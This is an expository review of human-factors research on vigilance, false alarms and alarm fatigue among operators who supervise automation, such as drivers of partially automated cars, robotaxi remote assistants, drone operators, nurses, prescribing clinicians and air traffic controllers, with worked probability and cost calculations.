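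The driving experiment also does not show how much of the decline in vigilance was due to automation, because nobody drove the same road by hand. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues note in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* that earlier research had found vigilance declines during both manual and fully automated driving. The relevant question for road safety is whether drivers' vigilance declines faster when the car steers.

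The experiment offers some evidence on whether the decline occurs only with artificial displays. Szalma and colleagues found in 2014 that observers who moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene did not get worse over time, but Greenlee's drivers did, so a realistic scene does not prevent the decline by itself. However, the driving scene was still very repetitive, with the same grey car at every junction.

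### Remote assistants for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its operating company may employ remote assistants. When the car's software can't reliably determine how to proceed, for example because a road worker is waving the car past a row of cones, it can send a query to an assistant. The assistant looks at the camera images and responds, while the car continues to drive itself.

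Unlike the people in Mackworth's clock test, the assistant doesn't have to notice that something needs attention. The request appears on a screen and can stay there until someone deals with it, like the blinking button in the drone experiment. The main risks are a slow answer, which may leave the car blocking traffic, and a wrong one, which may send it somewhere it shouldn't go.

The job may also involve much more work than supervising Hart's drones. If an assistant serves $N$ cars, each car sends $r$ questions an hour and each answer takes $t$ hours, the assistant is busy for a share $Nrt$ of the time. Suppose an assistant serves 40 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds. If each car sends one question every four hours, the assistant is busy for about 8% of the time. If each car sends four questions an hour, the work would take 80 minutes of every hour, which is more than one person can do.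 To tell whether assistants are idle or overloaded, one therefore needs to know how often the cars send questions and how long the answers take, as well as the number of cars per assistant.

A wrong answer does not show that the assistant was bored or complacent. The images may have been unclear, the question may have been badly worded, or the assistant may have been hurrying because other cars were waiting. An investigator would need to know what the assistant saw, how long they looked and how many other requests were open. The same applies to errors made by people who review only the cases an AI system is unsure about.

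### Ways to redesign the job

The simplest remedy is a shorter watch. In the Army study, accuracy at the slower rate averaged about 82.5% over two hours. If a fresh soldier had taken over every half-hour and started at 92% each time, the average would have been 90%, and misses would have fallen from 17.5% to 10%. This assumes that rest restores performance completely and that nothing goes wrong during the handover. Kelley and colleagues tested neither assumption, though they suggested switching operators between tasks at set intervals.

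Handovers are a problem in some jobs. If operators needed as long to prepare as Bainbridge's plant operators did, they would spend up to half an hour getting ready for each half-hour watch. Short watches make more sense when each signal can be understood by itself, like a symbol on a map. They also require a second person to take over, which a lone driver, such as Uber's test driver in Tempe in 2018, doesn't have.

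Side tasks have weaker support. Cummings told Chu that occasional busywork or distraction might keep operators engaged, but she was drawing on an experiment in which participants had chosen their own distractions. Kelley and colleagues assigned some soldiers the side task of keeping a drone's camera pointed at a target by hand. Others had five minutes of bright blue-green light before the watch and again in the break. Neither measure had a clear benefit, but with only five to ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed one.

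A useful side task would at least get some work done while the operator waits. Hart's results suggest that the task should not be adjusting the automation, because participants who did more of that made the automatic tracking worse. It should also be easy to abandon, since an operator who wants to finish a paragraph or a form may respond late. Reading and paperwork are unsuitable for drivers, who have to keep their eyes on the road.

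Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to reproduce the second-best drone operator's habit of switching attention. Nine participants each supervised drones in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes to prompt them to look at the screen and one without. The chimes made no significant difference to scores or attention, and average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants were confused when the chimes prompted them to pay attention and they already were.

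These participants may have been poorly suited to the test. They were distracted only about 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment, and most were not prone to boredom. The most distracted participant did follow the chimes, and his score in that session was above the group's average. He scored higher without chimes, but that was his second session, so he had had more practice. One person's results are weak evidence, but a system that prompted people only when they had looked away would avoid the confusion.

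The evidence for artificial signals is better. In clock-test experiments from the late 1950s and 1960s, performance held up better when experimenters added signals that resembled the real ones. Signals that looked very different did not help. This may be another reason the chimes failed, since they sounded like a doorbell and resembled nothing the drone operators had to find. Artificial signals also let a supervisor tell operators at once whether they have missed something, which is rarely possible with real failures. Jane Mackworth found in 1965 that such feedback improved sensitivity and reduced the decline. However, Bainbridge's objection that staged failures undermine trust applies here too.

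Employers could also choose people who cope well with monotony. Chu reports that conscientiousness was common among the best drone operators, but Cummings warned that conscientious people might hesitate to fire a weapon. In the later experiment, the link between conscientiousness and performance was marginal and appeared only in the sessions without chimes.

When machines such as robotaxis send requests for help, the employer can pool the requests so that any free assistant answers the next one. If ten assistants each serve their own group of cars and are busy 10% of the time, a request has a 10% chance of arriving while its assistant is occupied. If all the requests go into one queue, three assistants can handle them. Each would be busy a third of the time, and by a standard queueing formula a request would have about a 9% chance of waiting. Pooling therefore keeps assistants busier without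 making the cars wait longer.

That calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, and it does not measure how well people answer them. A citywide power cut that disables traffic lights could make many cars request help at once, and three assistants would fall behind much sooner than ten. The employer could assign the other seven to different work and call them in when the queue grows. An assistant who takes whatever request comes next may also know nothing about the car or the street, and would need time to understand the scene before answering. Pooling also cannot help with failures that the car does not detect, because it then sends no request.

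## Experiments on false alarms, missed hazards and the decision to respond

With a warning, such as the blinking button in the drone experiment, operators do not have to notice a problem unaided. But the warning only helps if they act on it, and people often respond late or not at all. Sometimes that is a mistake, but ignoring warnings can be sensible if most are false and each one takes time to deal with.

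### How often a warning is right

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a detector sounds for 95% of hazards and 5% of safe cases. In 100,000 cases there are 100 hazards, and the detector sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 4,995 of the 99,900 safe cases. Only 95 of its 5,090 warnings, or about 1.9%, are correct.

This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). If $b$ is the base rate, $h$ the share of hazards the detector catches and $f$ the share of safe cases for which it sounds, Bayes' rule gives

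$$\text{PPV}=\frac{hb}{hb+f(1-b)}.$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are correct warnings, and the denominator is the share that are warnings of any kind. The answer is much lower than many people expect from a detector that is 95% accurate for both hazards and safe cases. Those figures give the chance of a warning when a hazard is present or absent, but the operator needs the chance of a hazard after a warning. The odds of a hazard are 1 to 999 before the warning. The warning multiplies them by 19, which raises them to only about 1 to 53.

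Catching more hazards would hardly change this. If a detector caught all of them but still sounded in 5% of safe cases, only 2.0% of its warnings would be real. For half its warnings to be real, it would have to sound in fewer than 1 in 1,000 safe cases instead of 1 in 20. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value. Most designers in safety-critical work don't choose strict thresholds. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set the threshold very low to avoid missing hazards, so most alarms are false.

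The same detector stays silent in 94,910 of the 100,000 cases, and only five of those contain a hazard. An operator therefore has very good reason to rely on its silence, but may have little reason to comply with its alarms.

### When a response is worth its cost

A warning that is right 1.9% of the time may still deserve a response if the hazard is bad enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a hazard is present, $C$ the cost of a needless response, and $M$ the extra cost of ignoring a real hazard instead of responding to it. Responding wastes $(1-p)C$ on average, and ignoring the warning loses $pM$ on average. Responding is therefore cheaper when

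$$p>\frac{C}{C+M}.$$

If ignoring a real hazard adds 100 minutes compared with responding to it, and a needless response takes one minute, the operator should respond whenever the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 1/101, or 1.0%. The operator should therefore respond to every warning, even though about 98 in 100 responses will be wasted.

Now suppose the employer introduces a speed target, and the penalty for falling behind makes each needless response equivalent to losing three minutes. The threshold rises to 3/103, or 2.9%, and the operator does better to ignore every warning. Responding to all 5,090 warnings would lose the operator about 15,000 minutes, while ignoring them all would lose 9,500. The detector is as good as before and the operator is no lazier or more trusting, but the speed target has made it reasonable to ignore the warnings.

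Ignoring these warnings may still be bad for others. The operator loses time on a needless response, but a patient or passenger may bear most of the harm from a missed hazard. If the operator bears only half of the 100-minute loss, a warning must have at least a 2.0% chance of being real to justify a response, even without the speed target. This detector's warnings fall just short of that. An employer who wants people to respond to such warnings has to make responding less burdensome or improve the warnings.

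### Breznitz and Bliss on crying wolf

The standard source for the cry-wolf effect is *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In his experiments, people faced the threat of a shock and received a series of warnings before it was due. They had three minutes to protect themselves and could do so at any point before the shock. Most of those who took protective action did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz studied how false alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour, and tried to find conditions in which one would change without the other. This distinction matters for interpreting the results because someone who is no longer afraid may still decide that protection is worth the trouble.

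Getty and colleagues studied how quickly people responded to warnings with different predictive values. Researchers usually cite their experiment as evidence that false alarms make operators slower to respond. However, operators may respond slowly because they are checking whether the warning is true, not because they are indifferent to it.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) examined how many alarms people answer. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the probability that an alarm was true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

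The small minority had the better strategy, at least if the alarms were indistinguishable and the consequences of each kind of error stayed the same, because the response rule then gives the same answer for every alarm. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a needless response is as bad as a missed hazard. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% is right only when they respond to a true alarm or ignore a false one, which happens $0.75\times0.75+0.25\times0.25$, or 62.5%, of the time.

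In real work, people may have good reasons to answer only some alarms. A pilot has a higher $C$ during a difficult approach than in level flight, and may sensibly ignore an alarm during the approach that would be worth answering otherwise. But these reasons would make the response rate equal the alarm's reliability only by coincidence. Matching looks more like a habit that people bring to uncertain events than a calculation of whether responding is worthwhile. Matching also means that halving the share of alarms that are true should roughly halve the response rate, with no sharp point at which people stop responding.

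### Warnings that deserve less attention than they get

If a light comes on equally often whether or not there is a fault, then $h=f$ and the predictive value equals the base rate. The operator learns nothing from the light and should ignore it, but people find this hard. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students classify items in a task that resembled running a production plant, using a warning indicator whose validity differed between groups. The students partly adjusted to the indicator's validity, but they kept responding to non-valid warnings throughout the experiment, even as their performance improved. Non-valid warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were built into the display the students were judging.

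*Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001) reports more selective behaviour. Participants saw a green cue for "safe" or a red one for "danger" before each set of numbers appeared. They tended to ignore cues with low or no validity and rely only on highly valid ones. Perhaps a cue is easier to dismiss when it appears before the evidence and separately from it, rather than in the middle of it. Still, simply having cues changed how willing people were to take risks.

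People can also give a good warning too little weight. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to inspect pictures of vertical bars and use the bars' length to pick out the "faulty products", which made up half of the total. The students first worked alone and then with an aid that showed a red or green cue. The cue was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. The researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that a person working alone should be right about 80% of the time. Every correct decision earned ten points towards a lottery, and every wrong one lost ten.

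The students with the better aid trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves, although it was more accurate than they were, and they did not follow it enough. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust, their use of the aid and their accuracy. Many operators never get such feedback. A guard who ignores an alarm may not find out for weeks, if at all, that there was an intruder.

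Students also used the worse aid, and feedback did not stop them. Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse because, in their view, people who are better than the machine should work by hand. That seems too strict. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's own, someone who is right 80% of the time can use an aid that is right 70% of the time to decide the cases they are least sure about. By a standard signal-detection calculation, they would then be right about 83% of the time. The mistake would be to give the aid more weight than that.

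### False alarms, misses and the second task

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms damage only compliance and misses damage only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which became a journal article in 2007, tested this with 32 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and participants had to press a key when the needle left it. The experimenters told them that both tasks mattered equally and paid bonuses for performance.

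A gauge failed in half of the 80 trials that followed practice. One group had no aid. The others heard a voice alert from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each imperfect aid was right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told participants which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
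|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

People whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than people with no aid. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so their slowness probably came from checking the gauge first. They also agreed with 35% of the false ones. Misses had no such effect on compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, its users responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with the perfect aid.

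The group with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed, whereas people in the 1993 flight simulation whose computer had constant reliability caught only about a third. The aid in the later experiment missed four failures out of five, and its users knew that it would miss some, so they were unlikely to become complacent. Their vigilance hurt their performance on the joystick task, where their average error was 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for people with the perfect aid or no aid.

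The division did not hold for the other aid, which gave false alarms but never missed a failure. Its users could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke, yet their joystick error before any alert averaged 243. This was significantly worse than with the perfect aid, but not significantly worse than with the miss-prone aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. An earlier paper by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's eyes in a drone simulation with similar aids. As Dixon and colleagues describe the result, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the raw readings and away from their other tasks. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* found the same asymmetry.

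Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, and so may lead people to judge the aid generally unreliable. They also consider whether people looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert, but doubt this because decisions after an alert were slower, not faster.

The early-looking explanation deserves more credit than the paper gives it. With this aid, an alert sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Participants therefore knew at the start of each trial that they would almost certainly have to read a difficult gauge within seconds. Working out the safe range in advance would be sensible preparation, even for someone who believed that silence meant all was well. The slow decisions don't rule this out, because verifying every alert takes longer than simply obeying it, even with preparation. If this is right, rarer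 false alarms might do much less damage to reliance. The experiment also had only eight people in each group, and few real systems sound in 80% of safe cases.

According to a review by Drnec and colleagues, most people keep using automation, and benefit from it, as long as its errors are predictable and occur no more than about 30% of the time. Both of the imperfect aids in this experiment were wrong 40% of the time.

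### People who follow wrong prompts

The dangers described so far come mostly from people doing too little when a warning sounds. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka on research done with Kathleen Mosier, describes experiments in which people did too much. In the first, 80 students tracked a moving target, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched four gauges. Half had a monitoring aid that indicated when they needed to respond and what to do. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

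The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of students followed all six.

The students guessed on average that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain their errors. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

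The results don't contradict the cry-wolf experiments, because the warnings were so much better. About 94% of this aid's prompts were correct, compared with 56% of the alerts from Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid. It helps to add a third choice to the response rule, which is to check before acting. If a check costs $k$ and always reveals the truth, it beats blind obedience only when

$$k<(1-p)C.$$

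At $p=0.94$, checking a prompt is worthwhile only if the loss from the check is less than about 6% of the loss from a needless response. At $p=0.56$, the limit is 44%. As prompts become more accurate, checking each one becomes less worthwhile, so the operator will follow a larger share of the few wrong ones.

Overall, students who had the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid was right about 88 of the events, so students with the aid did hardly any better than the aid would have done alone. That is a poor result if the human is there to catch the machine's mistakes.

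A second experiment tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Having a second person made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong instructions or missed unprompted events, although the second person was also busy with multiplication problems. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt did not help, and neither did training that told people they *must* verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of unprompted events missed.

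The training helped students with wrong prompts but not with missed events, probably because even a wrong prompt reminds them to follow the advice and check the gauges. When the aid misses an event, students get no reminder, so they have to keep checking all the time.

### Hazard warnings for drivers

Warnings for drivers face a severe base-rate problem because near-collisions are so rare. Earlier warnings would give drivers more time, but they would also be based on less certain predictions, so more of them would be false alarms. Song and Wolfe (2026) tested how people cope with badly timed or wrong warnings in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* Participants watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds, some of which showed a hazard, such as a car pulling into the road.

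In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 young drivers pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or right. In most trials of one block, three quick beeps sounded between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after. The beeps made people faster at every timing, and earlier beeps helped more. With half a second's notice, people responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps and the hazard started together. Song and Wolfe put the greatest benefit at about 400 milliseconds, in which time a car at 60 miles an hour travels almost 11 metres. Accuracy stayed above 90%, though it fell by about 3% with the earliest beeps. People benefited from the beeps even though a fifth of the trials in that block had none.

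The second experiment added false alarms. Only half the clips contained a hazard, and 48 new participants had to press a key if they saw one. In clips with a hazard, any beeps started at the same moment as the hazard. The presence or absence of beeps correctly indicated whether there was a hazard in 80% of trials for one group and 50% for the other.

The beeps did not make people in either group significantly faster or more accurate at detecting hazards. Song and Wolfe's analysis favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy. They concluded that participants had ignored the beeps.

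Ignoring the beeps was right for the 50% group. Half of the clips contained hazards and half of the beeps were correct, so a beep did not change the probability of a hazard. In the 80% group, a beep raised that probability from 50% to 80%, but these participants were alert, had nothing else to do, and could find the hazards about as well without help. The average accuracy was 93%, which left little room for improvement. A tired or distracted driver might have found the same beeps useful.

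It is also uncertain whether false alarms were the cause. The second experiment introduced false alarms, but it also changed how common hazards were and what participants had to decide. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, so a beep could only signal when to respond. In the second, half the clips had no hazard, so participants first had to decide whether there was anything to respond to, and responses took much longer, about 1.67 seconds. Participants also did not ignore the beeps altogether, since beeps in clips without a hazard made them quicker to report that there was none.

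Song and Wolfe review earlier driving simulator studies, which were often more favourable to warnings. In some, drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even when more than a fifth of the warnings were false. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter more than the rate. Several of the simulator studies had eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while their own participants heard at least 20. Drivers also forgive an alarm if they can see why the system gave it. A warning about a pedestrian who steps towards the kerb and then stops is unnecessary, but it does not make the system look broken.

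Studies of police-reported crashes have found that cars with forward collision warnings crash less often, although few of the warnings precede a near-collision. By the response rule, such a warning can be worth heeding even if it is nearly always wrong, because a false warning causes the driver very little trouble, perhaps a glance or a touch on the brake, and a crash does great harm.

In a simulator study by Fu and colleagues (2019), drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system were less affected when it missed a hazard than drivers whose system had been perfect until then. This agrees with the finding that false alarms reduce reliance, though in this case the reduced reliance helped drivers.

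### Warnings with more than one level

An ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the evidence of a hazard is weak or strong. A graded warning has two or more levels, so the operator can save the full response for the stronger ones. If the detector in the earlier example marks 560 of its 5,090 warnings as strong, and 60 of those are real, a strong warning is right 10.7% of the time. The other 4,530 warnings include 35 real hazards, so a weak warning is right only 0.8% of the time.

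At the original loss of one minute per needless response, the threshold for responding is 1.0%, and the operator should respond only to strong warnings. This policy loses 500 minutes to needless responses and 3,500 to missed hazards, a total of 4,000, compared with 4,995 for responding to every warning. When the speed target raises the loss to three minutes per needless response, the total rises to 5,000, still far below the 9,500 lost by ignoring every warning. The graded alarm therefore remains useful under the speed target, unlike the single-level alarm.

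A designer could get the same result more simply by raising the threshold so that weak warnings never sound. Keeping them makes sense if the operator sometimes has other evidence. A nurse who already thinks a patient looks unwell might put the odds of trouble at ten times the usual level, and a weak warning would then be right about 7% of the time. Keeping them also makes sense if the operator is sometimes idle, since a check then takes almost no time away from other work.

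Experimental support for graded warnings is limited. Song and Wolfe describe a driving simulator study by Lee and colleagues (2004) in which drivers with graded alerts responded inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings than drivers with a single-level alert, and trusted the system more. Shariatmadari and colleagues (2025) found in another simulation that a three-level warning kept drivers' eyes on the road better than a two-level one, but it is unclear how either would have compared with a single-level warning.

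Both studies tested distracted drivers following a car that braked, and the warning levels reflected how urgent the danger was, which can differ from how certain it is. A system can detect a hazard with high certainty when it is still ten seconds away, or with low certainty when a shape just in front of the car could be a child or a shadow. In the second case, a mild tone chosen to reflect the low certainty may delay the driver's response in a way that a false alarm would not. A warning that conveys only certainty doesn't tell the operator how much time there is to check.

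People may also treat all the warning levels alike. Most of Breznitz's participants who protected themselves did so at Warning A, without waiting for B or C. They had little reason to wait if acting early had no more drawbacks than acting late. But an operator who responds fully to every weak warning doesn't benefit from having separate levels.

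## Alarms in hospitals and air traffic control

Nurses and air traffic controllers work with alarms for years alongside their other duties. Most of these alarms need no action, but a missed alarm can be fatal. Participants in warning experiments usually deal with one alarm system for an hour or two, and nobody gets hurt if they ignore it. In hospitals, nurses who have had many alarms that needed no action tend to respond more slowly, but a study of air traffic controllers found little sign of this.

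### How many hospital alarms need a response

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units treated 461 patients in that time, and their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most of these were only text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one roughly every four minutes.

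Nurse scientists compared 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded traces and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, produced 45% of these alarms. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

A true alarm may also need no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but under the guideline that Drew and colleagues cite, episodes shorter than 30 seconds do not require drug treatment. The researchers excluded one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Among the other patients, 168 alarms for this rhythm were true, and 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or more. All 12 were life-threatening, and they made up about one in 300 of the alarms for ventricular tachycardia.

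Staff could have prevented some of the alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm with a heart rate of about 130 to 135, and the monitor's upper alarm limit was 130. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

### Filming nurses' responses

Hospital regulators were already blaming alarm fatigue for deaths, but there was little evidence from hospitals that unnecessary alarms made staff respond more slowly. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for such evidence at a children's hospital. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in a patient's room. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half were on a general ward.

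The researchers called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward. About three-quarters of these alarms in intensive care were accurate, so faulty readings were not the main problem there. Of the heart-rate alarms in intensive care, 95% were accurate but only 1% were actionable. Wider heart-rate limits might have reduced the number of unnecessary alarms, whereas better sensors would have made little difference.

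When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the door or window. They also counted the patient's non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, time to answer 90% | Ward, median response | Ward, time to answer 90% |
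|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower after 80 or more unnecessary alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, and the difference was in the slowest responses. The 80-or-more category included only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

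A cry-wolf effect is one of several possible explanations for this pattern. Patients whose monitors sound constantly may differ from other patients, and their nurses may be busier. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for either. They did compare nurses with themselves, so the result isn't simply due to some nurses being slower than others.

Slow responses can also cause alarms. If a sensor slips off a child's finger, the monitor may keep sounding alarms until someone puts it back. If the nurse is with another patient for an hour, dozens of unnecessary alarms may build up, each with a long response time, even though the nurse is no less willing to respond. This could explain part of the pattern on the ward, where the longest delays were about an hour.

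Four of the nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras. This would make the response times shorter than usual, but it doesn't explain why the times got longer after more alarms.

### Overloaded nurses and idle watchers

Unlike the radar operators and drone supervisors in vigilance research, nurses are overloaded, so their slow responses have a different cause. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, describes nurses who are responsible for several patients and must decide whose alarm to answer first. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites an estimate that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. A nurse may therefore be late because she is busy with another patient, even if she heard the alarm immediately and took it seriously.

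A larger study by Bonafide's group supports this explanation. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that the researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children over 551 hours, and this time could examine several influences together. Nurses with only one patient responded faster, but they should have been slower if having too little to do caused slow responses.

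Nurses also came sooner when no family member was with the child, which makes sense if a parent at the bedside can call for help. They answered actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) gives the general average as over ten minutes. Nurses seem to have often known which alarms mattered before they reached the room, perhaps from the type of alarm or what they knew about the child.

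That finding is encouraging but rests on few cases, because fewer than 1% of the alarms were actionable. Arriving promptly may also make an alarm more likely to count as actionable, since a nurse who comes ten minutes later may find that the child has recovered and there is nothing to do.

One result does look like a vigilance decrement. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which would make them about three times as long after eight hours. But the cause may be different, because nursing is tiring in a way that watching a quiet screen is not. A side task, which might help a bored drone operator, would delay a nurse further.

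Bonafide and colleagues suggested that years of unnecessary alarms may matter more than unnecessary alarms in the last two hours. Consistent with this, nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, though they may also have been less able to tell which alarms could wait. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a 2025 survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against the suggestion, because days worked per month are a poor measure of exposure over a career.

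### Drug-safety alerts and repeated reminders

Doctors also get on-screen warnings while prescribing, for instance that two drugs interact or that the patient has an allergy. They can dismiss these with a click, and usually do. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite override rates of 49 to 96% from earlier research. They examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, covering about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

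Workload made no measurable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those who saw more patients than the median accepted 20.7% of reminders, and the rest accepted 21.7%. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point rise in this share, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. Each additional reminder per visit lowered acceptance by 30%.

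Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall further. Nearly a third of these alerts were repeats. The estimated effect of repetition was similar to that for reminders, but it was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other factors.

These results do not show that time pressure is harmless. The researchers measured workload by patients and visits per year, which mainly reflects how much each clinician worked. Someone who works two days a week may see few patients in a year and still be rushed all day. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, hospital staff mentioned time pressure and badly timed alerts. One said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another reason.

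Low acceptance may also cause some of the repetition. A flu vaccine reminder stops for the year once the doctor gives the vaccine, but will probably reappear if the doctor declines. Clinicians who accept fewer reminders would therefore receive more repeats and more reminders per visit, even if repetition had no effect on whether they accept them.

Ancker and colleagues also checked whether alerts lose their effect as the novelty wears off. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak and then a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But in an earlier trial they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

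An override can be correct. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has good reason to dismiss the same warning at the next renewal. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time. Nobody reviewed the individual decisions, so the records don't show how often they were right.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

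An air traffic controller gets a conflict alert when software projects that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied 607 of these alerts for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in centres that handle cruising aircraft and 44% of those around airports. None of these cases led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert.

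The researchers estimated that 81 to 87% of the alerts were a nuisance. The same team gave lower figures in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), 62% for cruising aircraft and 44% around airports. These figures count only the alerts that got no response. Adding the alerts that came after the controller had already acted gives 87% and 81%, so the two estimates seem to differ only in whether a correct but late alert counts as a nuisance.

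In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested directly for a cry-wolf effect. They used recorded aircraft tracks from around 495 conflict alerts at centres that handle cruising traffic to work out which alerts were true and how controllers had responded. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58%.

Air traffic control centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response. This alone is no cause for concern, because controllers who answered every true alert and ignored every false one would leave 28% of alerts unanswered at one centre and 58% at another. The researchers found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect, in which controllers miss true alerts or answer them later where false ones are common. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

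A controller can check an alert more easily than a nurse can check an alarm. The aircraft are already on the display that the controller is watching, so a conflict is often visible before the software reports it, and checking an alert may take only a glance. The controller also has information that may not be available to the software, such as an instruction for a climbing aircraft to level off before it reaches the other one's altitude. The controller can therefore identify a false alert quickly and with certainty, while a nurse outside the room may have to leave another patient to find out whether an alarm is false.

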